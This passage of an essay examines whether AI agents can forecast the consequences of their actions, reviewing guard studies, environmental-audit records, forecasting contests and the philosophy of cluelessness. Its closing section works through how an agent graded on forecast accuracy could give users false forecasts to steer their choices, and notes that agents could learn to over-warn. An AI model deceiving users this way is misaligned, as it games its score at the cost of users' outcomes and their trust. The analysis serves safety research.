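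### Newer agents, with and without forecasts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, separated the forecast from what the agent does with it. They tested four newer models in three arrangements:

- **No forecast.** The agent worked as usual.
- **Optional forecast.** The agent could ask a world model about a proposed action, and was free to ignore the answer.
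- **Enforced forecast.** A guard forecast the results of each action it was set to check and blocked those that looked too risky. The agent then had to propose something else, much as in SafePred.

In the main tests, the same model served as both the agent and the world model. The first environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office work such as filing reports and making bookings. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and drops when an agent uses a tool, opens a record or passes on information without permission. Its completion score includes partial credit.

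| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

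Enforced forecasts made all four agents safer on office work, by 3 to 10 points. GLM's task completion fell by 8 points and GPT's by 5, while the other two agents' fell little or not at all. Optional forecasts made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe.

The second environment, IS-Bench, simulates household jobs with hazards such as electric shocks. This table shows the percentage of jobs that the agent both finished and, as far as the test could confirm, finished safely:

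| Agent | No forecast | Optional | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Only Gemini clearly benefited. GPT also improved by 2 points on a version of the score that leaves out jobs whose safety the test couldn't determine. With enforced forecasts, the share of jobs finished, safely or not, fell by about 4 percentage points for every agent except Qwen.

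Small differences in the household results probably mean very little. When forecasts were optional, GPT never used the forecasting tool in any household job, but its score still fell by 5.5 points. Forecasts can't have caused that drop, so either the scores vary this much by chance or just being offered the tool changes how the agent behaves.

Enforcing forecasts also greatly increased token use. The average office task used about 135,000 tokens without forecasts, 288,000 with optional ones and 850,000 with enforced ones, 6.3 times the number without forecasts. On household jobs, enforcement roughly tripled the number, from 45,000 to 141,000. The guard rereads the rules and the history for every action it checks, and each blocked action leads to a new proposal and another check.

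When agents could choose whether to ask for a forecast, they did so in 25% to 47% of office tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. In office tasks, they nearly always changed something after getting a forecast, but the changes seldom turned an unsafe action into a safe one, with correction rates between 0% and 20%.

### Risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, using recordings of past runs. They gave seven models the history of a run up to some point and the next proposed action, then asked whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. Counting the proposed action as the first, the questions went as far as the sixth action on office work and the third on household jobs.

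Accuracy turned out to be misleading because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 actions in 100 are risky, and a model catches two of them without raising any false alarms. It is right about 92 of the 100 actions, but its *recall*, the share of real risks it catches, is 20%.

Several models had good accuracy but poor recall, and their recall dropped sharply after the first action. Qwen3.5-27B's recall on office work was lower at every later step than at the first, regardless of which rules the researchers supplied or how they asked for the forecast. Recall dropped less for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to simulate agents' environments. Supplying the full rules for the task also helped some models.

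Forecasting is difficult partly because the world model has to predict what the agent will do next as well as the effect. If it predicts that the agent's fourth action will be to send a draft for review, the forecast will show no risk at that step, even if the agent publishes the draft instead.

A guard that checks every action gets another chance to stop an agent from publishing, because it checks again just before the agent publishes. Weak recall matters more when an early step does the damage. Once an agent has deleted the login records, the guard has no later action to block, and a forecast covering six actions would end long before the audit.

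### Why backwards forecasts scored well on safety

Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in office work with enforced forecasts to test whether agents used what they said. One change reversed every risk judgement, so an action that the world model had rated dangerous was labelled safe, and vice versa.

| Agent | Safety: normal forecast | Safety: reversed | Completion: normal forecast | Completion: reversed |
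|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 90.1 | 82.4 | 13.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 87.4 | 77.3 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 4.7 |

With the reversed guard, all three agents scored as safer because they hardly did anything. Most office actions are harmless, so this guard blocks most of what an agent tries. The safety score only deducts points for breaches, and a blocked agent has few chances to commit one. Anyone comparing only safety scores would choose the reversed guard, even though Gemini completed less than 5% of the work when it scored a perfect 100.

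In a milder test, the researchers replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Compared with normal forecasts, Qwen's safety rose by 3.5 points, but its task completion fell by 10.5 points. Zhao and colleagues read this as a sign that safety gains don't depend on the agent using the forecast's content.

The guard in this test still used the world model's original verdict to block actions, even when unrelated text replaced its explanation. The result suggests that blocking produced most of the safety, and that the explanation helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish. It doesn't show that the forecast was useless. The pattern also didn't hold for every model, since Gemini became less safe with the unrelated text.

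### Why checking each action wasn't enough

Zhao and colleagues next replaced the forecast with a trial run. They carried out the proposed action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment, and checked the result before allowing the real action. For a single action, this should work better than a prediction, as a dry run does.

Gemini scored 82.4 for safety, up from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts, and completed slightly more work. But Qwen scored 84.7 and GLM 73.8, both marginally lower than with ordinary forecasts, and all three models still broke rules.

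A trial run shows what one action does from the current state, and the available safety checks must flag any problem in the result. The trial doesn't test what the agent will do afterwards. For example, copying a customer list into a project folder may be acceptable until the agent shares the folder with a supplier. The guard also checks only the kinds of action selected in its settings, so the agent may break a rule with an untested action.

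Two of the cases that Zhao and colleagues describe show how a forecast can fail to help. In the first, an agent that could choose when to request forecasts asked for one before filing a compliance report. The world model checked the report for private details such as social security numbers, found none and gave a risk of zero. The agent took this as approval and filed the report. The evaluator then recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases, a risk the forecast had not covered.

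In the second case, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the first attempt and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the strip had no switch it could operate, so it proposed pouring again. Although nothing about the kettle or the power strip had changed, the world model now put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would manage the hazard. The guard allowed the action, and the agent failed both the safety check and the task. A rule that keeps an action blocked until the hazard is gone would have prevented this, just as a rule about finishing a rescue might have helped Winfield's robot.

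### When the simulator is accurate

Agents can also make poor use of forecasts that are nearly perfect. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out moves in an exact copy of the environment before making them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in a puzzle. They tested competence rather than safety, but errors in the forecasts can't explain why the agents used them poorly.

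The nine models varied in how often they used the simulator, from 7% of tasks to 99.6%, and five used it in fewer than 30%. With access to it, six did worse on average, one did the same and two did slightly better. Llama-4-Maverick, which used it nearly every time, dropped from a success rate of 35% to 27%. When the researchers required the models to simulate each action before taking it, average performance fell further.

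Some agents simulated the same few moves repeatedly without making progress, and others misread the results. Another common mistake was to simulate only the move the agent already favoured, which can confirm a bad idea and won't reveal a better one. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several options and comparing them. They also found that agents that called the simulator more often tended to fail more, though this may partly be because agents call it more on harder problems.

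GPT-5 was an encouraging exception. Its success rate on the frozen lake game rose from 77% to 89%, though it consulted the simulator in only about a fifth of its attempts. Forecasts are clearly useful in that game because one wrong step ends it. All nine models are now old, and a current model may well be better at choosing when to simulate.

### Forecasting the results of advice

An AI that only gives advice can use forecasts too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, had a model write an answer and then imagine what might happen in society if people followed it. The procedure works like this:

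1. The model lists events that could follow from the advice, then events that could follow from those.
2. It labels each one by likelihood, severity and how soon it would happen.
3. For the most important events, it names groups of people who would be affected, such as small business owners, and writes down their likely concerns.
4. It revises its answer in the light of those concerns.

GPT-4o compared the revised answers with answers from three other methods: reasoning step by step, choosing the best of several drafts, and a debate between models. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and the forecasts, the revised answers won 99% of comparisons on a set of openly harmful requests. On a set with long, deceptive prompts, they won 50% to 55% and lost about 40%. Sun and colleagues also wrote 100 requests whose dangers weren't obvious, and report that forecasting improved how well indirect harm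 was detected by more than 20%.

In the researchers' example, based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, an engineer asks for software that recognises an emissions test and changes how the engine runs. The model first explained how to build it. After forecasting a legal investigation and public anger, it advised against the idea. The example illustrates the method well but is weak evidence of foresight. Although the researchers removed the names and dates, the scandal was so widely reported that the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of it.

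The forecasts often weren't sound, either. Sun and colleagues found errors in the imagined chains of events, and 72% of those errors were causal, meaning that an event didn't properly follow from the one before. The forecasts also came with no estimate of how uncertain they were. Perhaps a prompt to think about who might get hurt improves an answer even when the forecast is wrong. Sun and colleagues didn't test this by giving the model irrelevant or reversed forecasts, as Zhao and colleagues later did with agents.

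### Why SafePred's results look so much better

Chen and colleagues reported near-perfect safety, and their agents finished more work. Zhao and colleagues used a similar check-and-revise loop but found smaller safety gains, and their agents often finished less work. Both results can be right because the two groups tested different things.

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
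| Agent | GPT-4o | Four newer models |
| World model | Qwen3-Max | Usually the same model as the agent |
| Main dangers | Planted instructions and bad judgement | Forbidden access to tools and data, household hazards |
| Tasks finished without a guard | 22% and 63% | Scores of 84 to 90, and 78% to 99% |
| Measure of safety | Share of tasks with no broken policy | Points lost for breaches, or share of jobs finished safely |

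Completion rose because GPT-4o was struggling, and SafePred gave it a stronger model that pointed out when it was repeating itself or had strayed from the task. When Chen and colleagues used a much smaller world model, SafePred-8B, completion on OS-Harm was 23%, barely above the 22% reached without a guard. An agent that already finishes 90% of its tasks has less to gain from such help, and a mistaken block is more likely to stop a task it would have completed.

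A stronger world model explains the gap in safety less well. Zhao and colleagues tried two other predictors with Qwen as the agent, and enforcement raised Qwen's safety score by only 3 to 4 points. The kind of danger probably matters more. SafePred's largest gain was on WASP, where the attacker's instruction is usually on the screen, so a guard can recognise it without predicting far ahead.

SafePred's rules were also unusually well suited to its tests. Chen and colleagues took the policies for each benchmark from the paper that introduced it, so the world model had a quite precise description of what the test would count as harm. A company's policies won't describe its future accidents as precisely.

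The tests are also scored differently. In Chen and colleagues' test, breaking one policy fails the whole task, so preventing a single breach can raise the task's score from 0 to 1, whereas on HarnessAudit it may add only a few points. The 12 points that SafePred gained on OS-Harm and the 10 that GLM gained on office work are therefore different quantities.

SafePred did much worse on other people's tests. Lin and colleagues ran it on four benchmarks and found that it flagged only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs. They were promoting a rival product, DreamGuard, which they had trained on one of the four benchmarks. They also measured whether SafePred raised an alarm, not whether its advice led the agent to a better action. Even so, results this low on four unfamiliar benchmarks show that SafePred is not close to 97% reliable in general.

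The best evidence that forecasts themselves help comes from tests that remove the forecast and keep the rest of the guard. On LPS-Bench, which involves planning long computer tasks, Xiong and colleagues recorded harmful outcomes in 84% of cases with no guard, 21% with a guard they had trained only to judge, and 7.5% with one that also forecast. The forecasting guard also interfered less with harmless work. On another test, agents completed 68% of that work with the forecasting guard, compared with 53% with the judge-only guard. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues removed the prediction step from DreamGuard, false alarms on one benchmark rose from 10% to 25%.

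Xiong and colleagues also gave their guard a true account of what would happen next, which no guard could have in real use. Harmful outcomes on LPS-Bench fell only a little further, from 7.5% to 5.3%, so some harm still got through even with an accurate forecast.

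## How far ahead can consequences be forecast?

How far ahead a forecast stays useful depends less on the length of time than on what could happen in the meantime to make it wrong. An agent can forecast almost perfectly that deleting 40 gigabytes of logs will free 40 gigabytes of disk space, and with some searching it can find out that auditors will want those logs in three months. It can also easily name the day in 2030 when a security certificate will expire. But it has little chance of forecasting what the company's customers will do if the audit goes badly, even a week later.

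### Four ways a forecast goes wrong

The forecaster may be missing a fact about the present. The PocketOS agent didn't know what its volume held, and the agent on the server doesn't know about the audit. An agent can often find the missing fact by checking, because somebody has usually written it down.

A tiny error can make a forecast fail even when the forecaster knows nearly everything. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer weather simulation from the middle of an earlier run, typing in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run matched the old one for a while and then produced completely different weather.

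Other people and programs also react to what the agent does. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook on flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and ten days later the higher one was $23.7 million. Neither rule looks dangerous to someone who forecasts only its next price. Human reactions are harder to forecast because people don't follow a fixed formula.

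An action may also have a kind of effect that nobody knows about yet. In the 1930s manufacturers began using CFCs in refrigerators because, unlike earlier coolants, they weren't toxic or flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. A careful assessment in 1930 would have checked for toxicity and flammability and approved CFCs.

For everyday commands, missing facts and other people's reactions probably limit forecasts most. Engineers design computers so that small errors don't grow, so a file copied a thousand times is normally unchanged.

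### Why better measurements add so little

Where small errors grow, they severely limit how far ahead a forecast is useful. Suppose an error doubles at each step, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is as large as the quantity being forecast. If the error starts as a fraction e of that quantity, after n steps it is a fraction e × 2ⁿ, which reaches 1 when n = log₂(1/e).

| Starting error | Steps until the forecast is useless |
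|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 |
| 0.0001% | 19.9 |

Measuring ten times more precisely adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, steps to the forecast, however precise the measurement was before. To get from 10 steps to 20, the forecaster has to measure about a thousand times more precisely.

Lorenz's accident fits this pattern. He later recalled that the difference between his two runs doubled about every four days. His rounding had removed about one part in 4,000, so the error needed about 12 doublings (log₂(4,000) ≈ 12) to grow as large as the value itself, which should have taken about 48 days. By his account, the runs lost all resemblance in the second month.

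A more intelligent forecaster can build a better model of the weather, but it still has to start from measurements. Even making those measurements a million times more accurate would extend the forecast only by the time it takes errors to double 20 times, which could be 80 days or a few seconds, depending on the system.

In many systems, errors shrink instead. Forecasting this evening's temperature in a room with a working thermostat doesn't require knowing exactly how warm the room is now. Similarly, if a nightly job restores a server's default settings, an agent that changes one of them can be fairly confident that it will be back at its default tomorrow.

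### Merton's five causes

The sociologist Robert Merton set out the human side of the problem in 1936, when he was 26. His essay, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", asked why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody planned, and gave five causes:

1. **Ignorance.** People don't have all the relevant facts. Sometimes they could get them, but it would take more time than the decision allows. Even with good knowledge, the same act can lead to a range of results.
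2. **Error.** People misjudge the situation, reason badly about what will follow, or carry out the plan badly. A common mistake is to assume that something will work because it worked last time.
3. **"Imperious immediacy of interest".** People want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will happen.
4. **Basic values.** People do what their values demand and don't think the consequences are relevant. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which made believers rich and so weakened their self-denial.
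5. **Self-defeating prediction.** A public forecast changes what people do and so makes itself false.

A more intelligent AI would avoid much of the prediction error because it would notice, for example, that the current server differs from the last one, or that MySQL can't undo some deletions that PostgreSQL can.

Reading the available files before running a command would remove only some of an agent's ignorance about the consequences. An agent that can read ten thousand files in a minute has less excuse for acting without the facts, but it can't read about an audit that only the finance director knows about.

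Immediacy of interest depends more on what someone wants than on how clever they are. In the database tests by Kaya and colleagues, any agent that looked could see the legal-hold marks, but the command was to free space now. A cleverer agent with the same single-minded interest in disk space might just free it faster. Pre-action assessment addresses this cause directly by making the agent consider other effects before it acts.

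Basic values are similar, since an agent following a fixed rule may not consider the consequences. A better forecaster could even make self-defeating predictions more common, because more people would act on its forecasts.

### What happened when people checked environmental forecasts

Since Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, US federal agencies have had to assess the consequences of any major action that would significantly affect the environment and publish a statement before acting. The statement covers the expected effects, the harm the agency can't avoid, the alternatives, and any resources the action would permanently use up. The agency may still go ahead even if the effects are bad. In 2023 Congress limited the statements to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which restricts how far ahead agencies must look without specifying a number of years.

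Many other countries adopted similar rules, so researchers could compare thousands of old forecasts with what happened. But EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, counts only a handful of studies that have tried to verify the predictions.

In 1991, Ralf Buckley published the first audit on a national scale, covering Australia. Canadian Consulting Engineer, a trade magazine, reports that he sampled 181 impact statements. Buckley excluded their many vague claims and kept only important, testable predictions that included a number. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This figure measures how close the predicted numbers were to the actual results, not the share of predictions that were right.

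Forecasts were also less accurate when they underestimated the damage, which is the most serious kind of error. Average accuracy was 33% in those cases, compared with 53% when the damage was as forecast or milder.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) reports a seemingly more favourable result from Britain. It used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 projects that had received planning permission. The auditors could check 488 of the predictions and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate.

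The auditors couldn't check the other 377 predictions, 44% of the total. A prediction may be too vague to test ("some disturbance to wildlife is possible"), or nobody may have measured the outcome. The share of all 865 predictions that came true or nearly so is therefore between 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, and 88%, if every one was right.

The two audits used different standards, so their findings don't really conflict. A prediction that noise will increase slightly can easily count as "nearly accurate", while a prediction of a 3-decibel increase is much easier to get wrong. An agent could similarly get a good record by warning before every command that the action "may affect some users".

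Neither figure covers effects that the statements left out. An auditor who starts from a list of predictions can see which ones failed, but has to look elsewhere for harm that nobody predicted, such as the missing login records in the server example.

The magazine also quotes the ecologist Joanne Treweek, who blamed the lack of monitoring for holding back better methods of prediction. Forecasters improve by finding out where they were wrong, but a consultant who predicts the effects of a dam may retire before those effects are known. An AI agent could learn much faster. If it forecasts that a disk will drop to 70% full, a program could check the figure a minute later. But an agent graded only on such quick checks would get no practice at forecasting later consequences, such as audits.

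### AI against the best human forecasters

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people do. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, while someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

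The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about the future. Some questions concern data series such as share prices. The rest come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events, and answering them more often takes judgement about something that has never happened before.

Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI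 to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

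Dominus (2026) also noted in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for market questions, and that this price is already a good forecast. By August, 442 of its forecasters had done worse than the price they were given. After correcting for the large number of comparisons, Dominus found none that had beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. A system may therefore rank high on these questions partly because it leaves a good price unchanged.

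The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first of these problems by having a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
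|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. The best individual professionals still did better than the best individual bots, taking the top four places. But in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, a bot was leading on 20 August and AI agents held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

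These contests measure forecasting skill better than they measure how far ahead an AI can forecast. A new system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its first ranking depends on how well it predicted events a few weeks ahead. The systems are also given their questions. An AI would probably do well if asked "Will the auditors ask for last March's login records?", but an agent clearing a disk would have to think of that question itself.

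Skill at forecasting familiar kinds of events also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting new ones. Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) notes that human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander points to many similar misses.

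### Forecasting an event and forecasting an effect

Before an agent acts, it needs to forecast the difference its action would make. Alexander separates this from two easier tasks, which look like this on the server:

- An *event forecast* answers "Will the company fail its audit?"
- A *conditional forecast* answers "If someone deletes the logs, will the company fail its audit?"
- A *causal forecast* answers "Would deleting the logs make the company fail its audit?"

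The conditional and causal answers can differ. Companies that delete old logs may tend to keep poor records, and would fail their audits anyway. A forecaster who has noticed that such companies often fail would give the right conditional answer without knowing whether keeping the logs would help.

Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually. Causal forecasts are harder to test because nobody can rerun history with one change. The institute plans to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on.

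Randomised experiments measure effects well because chance decides who receives the treatment. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans for recent economics studies and had them predict the results. Vivalt used only results released after each model's training data ended, so that the models would not already know them.

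The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies from person to person). For a choice that half of people make, that is about 2.7 percentage points. The error was small, but most of the effects were small too. The model's mean squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 that results from always predicting "no effect".

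The models were also fairly good at judging their own uncertainty. For each result, they gave a range meant to contain the answer 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75% to 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. An agent that could judge its uncertainty this well for its own commands would know which forecasts needed checking.

Vivalt's studies may have been unusually easy to forecast. They had detailed plans, the researchers had already chosen what to measure, and only about a tenth of the original questions remained after the matching and screening. A user who types "free up space" gives an agent much less information.

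*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from older and mostly smaller models, which simulated the participants in two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana. In Sweden, paying people 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Simulations with four models trained on related studies gave effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

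The researchers then trained the models on a fifth of the trial's participants. The models now predicted vaccination rates well and, in Sweden, partly predicted who would get vaccinated. But they still couldn't predict the treatments' effects. Their estimates of the payment's effect, 1.6 to 2.8 points, stayed close to the 1.6 points in their training sample. Across the five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of no effect.

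Batistoni and colleagues explain that a model can score very well at predicting who gets vaccinated even if it cannot predict the treatment's effect, because getting a 5-point effect right improves the Brier score by only about 0.002. Accuracy was similarly misleading in the agent tests by Zhao and colleagues, where several models were right about most actions but missed many of the risky ones.

The direction of an effect is easier to forecast than its size. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants reproduced the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments but could get the size wrong. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found the same for code changes, which are closer to agents' usual work. Five models predicted how 269 changes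 to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results.

All five models also underestimated the largest changes. For an improvement of 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Some of this underestimation is reasonable, because an uncertain forecaster should avoid extreme predictions. But a user reading such a forecast would tend to expect a slowdown from a change that was about to break the program.

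The natural sciences look harder still. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. They were right about 80% of the time on the outcomes they thought most predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated the outcome.

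The models in that test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and Vivalt's results suggest that newer models judge their uncertainty better, at least in economics. Nobody has published a comparable test for the side effects of office commands. The nearest evidence comes from agent safety tests, where models were much worse at catching risks after the first action.

### Does anyone know what their actions will lead to?

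The philosopher James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that we have almost no idea of the total consequences of anything we do. He meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall.

Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a century before Christ, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have foreseen where this kindness would lead, however carefully he had thought about it.

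The argument also applies to less dramatic cases. Which child two people have depends on the exact moment of conception, so anything that shifts their day by a few minutes can lead to a different person being born. That person affects other people's days and has different descendants. Over centuries, even a trivial act can change who exists, and its foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that if an act's rightness depends on its total effects, we can't know which acts are right.

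Many effects fade like ripples on a pond, as an older reply holds. An hour after a small traffic delay, the roads look the same as they would have anyway. But a change in who is born doesn't fade, because nothing later produces the person who would otherwise have been born.

Hilary Greaves gave a better reply in "Cluelessness" (2016). Suppose someone helps an old woman across the road. Helping her might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might leaving her at the kerb, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. The unforeseeable effects cancel out when we compare the two choices, so we can decide by the foreseeable benefit. Greaves called this *simple cluelessness* and thought it was no real obstacle to deciding what to do.

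Suppose helping her is certain to be worth 10 units, and its remote effects are equally likely to be worth +1,000,000 or −1,000,000. The remote effects average zero, so the expected value of helping is 10. Lenman had doubted that not knowing the odds justifies assuming they are equal. Greaves thought it did in cases like this one, where any story about helping has a matching story about not helping.

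She was more worried about *complex cluelessness*, in which we have real reasons to expect large remote effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example was giving money to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the future population, and people disagree about whether that effect will do good or harm. The reasons on each side don't match one for one, so they don't necessarily cancel out.

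Suppose the chance of a good remote outcome could reasonably be anything from 49.9% to 50.1%. The remote effects are then worth between −2,000 and +2,000 on average. Adding the 10 units that anyone can foresee only shifts that range to between −1,990 and +2,010.

One response is to pick a best guess anyway, say 50.02%, and act on it. Greaves found this unsatisfying because the choice of number seems arbitrary, and the decision depends entirely on it. Another response is to accept a range of probabilities and admit that neither option is clearly better. Lenman's response was to give up the idea that ethics depends on total consequences, and to hold people responsible for what they could reasonably foresee.

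Deleting a log file may well change who is alive in the year 2500, but so may keeping it, which makes this a case of simple cluelessness. The user only wants to know whether the deletion will cause trouble for the company, its customers or its auditors, and the agent can find out a good deal about that. It can't honestly promise that an action will have "no negative consequences", but it can forecast the next year and name the people it considered, so that somebody can later check the forecast.

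Complex cluelessness matters for much larger commands. If a government had an AI plan its malaria programme, the AI could forecast how many children bed nets would save over five years, and auditors could compare the forecast with clinics' records. The AI could also forecast the programme's effect on the world's population in two hundred years, but the government could not learn from any forecasting contest how much to trust that number.

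## Can the forecast and the report be trusted?

People usually decide whether to trust a forecaster by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Pre-action assessment makes this difficult, because when a warning stops an action, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. If the agent says that deleting the logs would get the company into trouble with its auditors, and the user keeps the logs, nobody learns whether the deletion would have caused that trouble.

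The user can check parts of the warning. Someone can look for another copy of the logs today, and in three months the company will know whether the auditors asked for them. But it won't know whether the auditors would have accepted some other record instead.

The agent's record will also omit more false alarms than missed dangers. Suppose it warns against 100 deletions, 90 of which would have been harmless, and the user cancels them all. No one will ever discover most of those 90 mistakes. If it calls another 100 deletions safe and five do damage, people will probably notice all five. An agent that learns only from the mistakes people notice will therefore learn to warn too often.

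### How an accuracy score can reward a lie

A developer could grade the agent only on the actions users take, but this gives the agent a reason to influence which actions they choose.

Suppose the user wants the old logs off the disk before staff arrive at nine, and can either compress them or move them to another server. The user always picks the method with the better forecast. The developer grades the agent by its Brier score, where lower is better. If the agent gives the true probability p, its average score is p × (1 − p).

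| Method | True chance of finishing by nine | Average score for an honest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Compress | 50% | 0.25 |
| Move | 25% | 0.1875 |

If the agent is honest, the user compresses the logs and the agent scores 0.25. If it says that compressing has only a 20% chance, the user moves the logs instead and the agent scores 0.1875. The lie improves the agent's score and halves the user's chance of finishing on time. The agent's record will still look excellent, because a quarter of the moves it gives a 25% chance will finish by nine and nobody will test its false forecast about compressing.

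The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm used these probabilities in 2010, with a different accuracy score, to illustrate a general result. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), the problem arises whenever a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best. No score that treats all outcomes alike can then ensure that the person takes the best action, so replacing the Brier score with another measure of accuracy doesn't help.

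Rewarding a second forecaster for correcting the first has a similar flaw. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The existing forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert knows that solar's chance is really 1/3, and earns points for improving the forecast of whichever option the company picks. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, whose forecast was already right, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert tells the truth about solar but claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company picks solar, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 of a point for correcting solar's forecast.

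An AI won't necessarily learn to steer people with false forecasts. If it trains on records of past decisions, its forecasts can't change which actions people took, so lying doesn't improve its score. The danger arises when developers train it on live decisions or keep whichever version has the best forecasting record. Hudson adds that a model trained only on past decisions might still start steering people once it can tell that they act on its forecasts.

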